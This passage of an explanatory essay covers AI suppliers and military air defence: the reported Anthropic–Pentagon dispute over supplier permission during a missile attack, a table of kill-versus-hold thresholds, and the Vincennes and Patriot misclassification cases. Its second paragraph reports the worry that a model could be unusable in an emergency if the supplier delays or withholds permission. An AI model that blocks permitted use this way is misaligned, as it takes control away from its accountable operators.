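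According to Futurism, a defence official claimed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a question about a hypothetical missile attack with "You could call us and we'd work it out". Anthropic responded that every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, later confirmed on a podcast that the debate involved Golden Dome, and gave the example of having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile (The Republic). The hypothetical was therefore part of the dispute, but the date, the type of missile and Amodei's answer remain uncertain.

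If the military needed a supplier's permission during an attack, the supplier could delay the response even though no command rule gave it that power. Michael worried that forces would get used to a model and then find they could not use it in an emergency, according to CBS News. The military and the supplier could avoid that by agreeing on the permitted uses before anyone installed the model.

### The cost of holding fire and the cost of a wrong shot

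The threshold test for a nuclear launch also applies to air and missile defence, where it compares the harm of a wrong shot with the harm of holding fire. The figures below include only deaths and are based on the assumption that a shot would always stop a real attack.

| If the target is either … | Deaths from a wrong shot | Deaths from holding fire | Fire if the chance of an attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
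| An airliner, or a jet that would do as much harm as the attack on the Stark | 290 | 37 | 89% |
| A two-seat friendly jet, or a missile that would kill 20 soldiers | 2 | 20 | 9% |
| A false track, or a missile that would kill 20 soldiers | 0 | 20 | Almost nothing |

Rogers would have needed to be much surer than the second crew before firing. But if he thought a hit could sink his ship and kill 400 sailors, he would have needed to be only 42 per cent sure. Escalation could make either mistake worse.

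One default for every target is therefore a poor choice. Automatic fire is easiest to justify against ballistic missiles in airspace with no friendly aircraft, while firing on anything that might carry people should require a person's approval. But the Patriot software classified aircraft as missiles, so a crew also needs an independent way to check the classification before trusting the automatic mode.

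Few of the designs for delaying retaliation work in the last minute of an air-defence engagement. The missiles from the Vincennes hit the airliner about 20 seconds after launch, which left almost no time to recall them, and delaying the order to fire by hours would have made it useless. Commanders can gain more time by acting before the target appears, such as by keeping a ship farther from an airport. The Vincennes detected the airliner 47 miles away, about seven and a half minutes' flight at its final speed. If the ship had been 100 miles from the airport and had detected the plane at take-off, its crew would have had nearly sixteen minutes.
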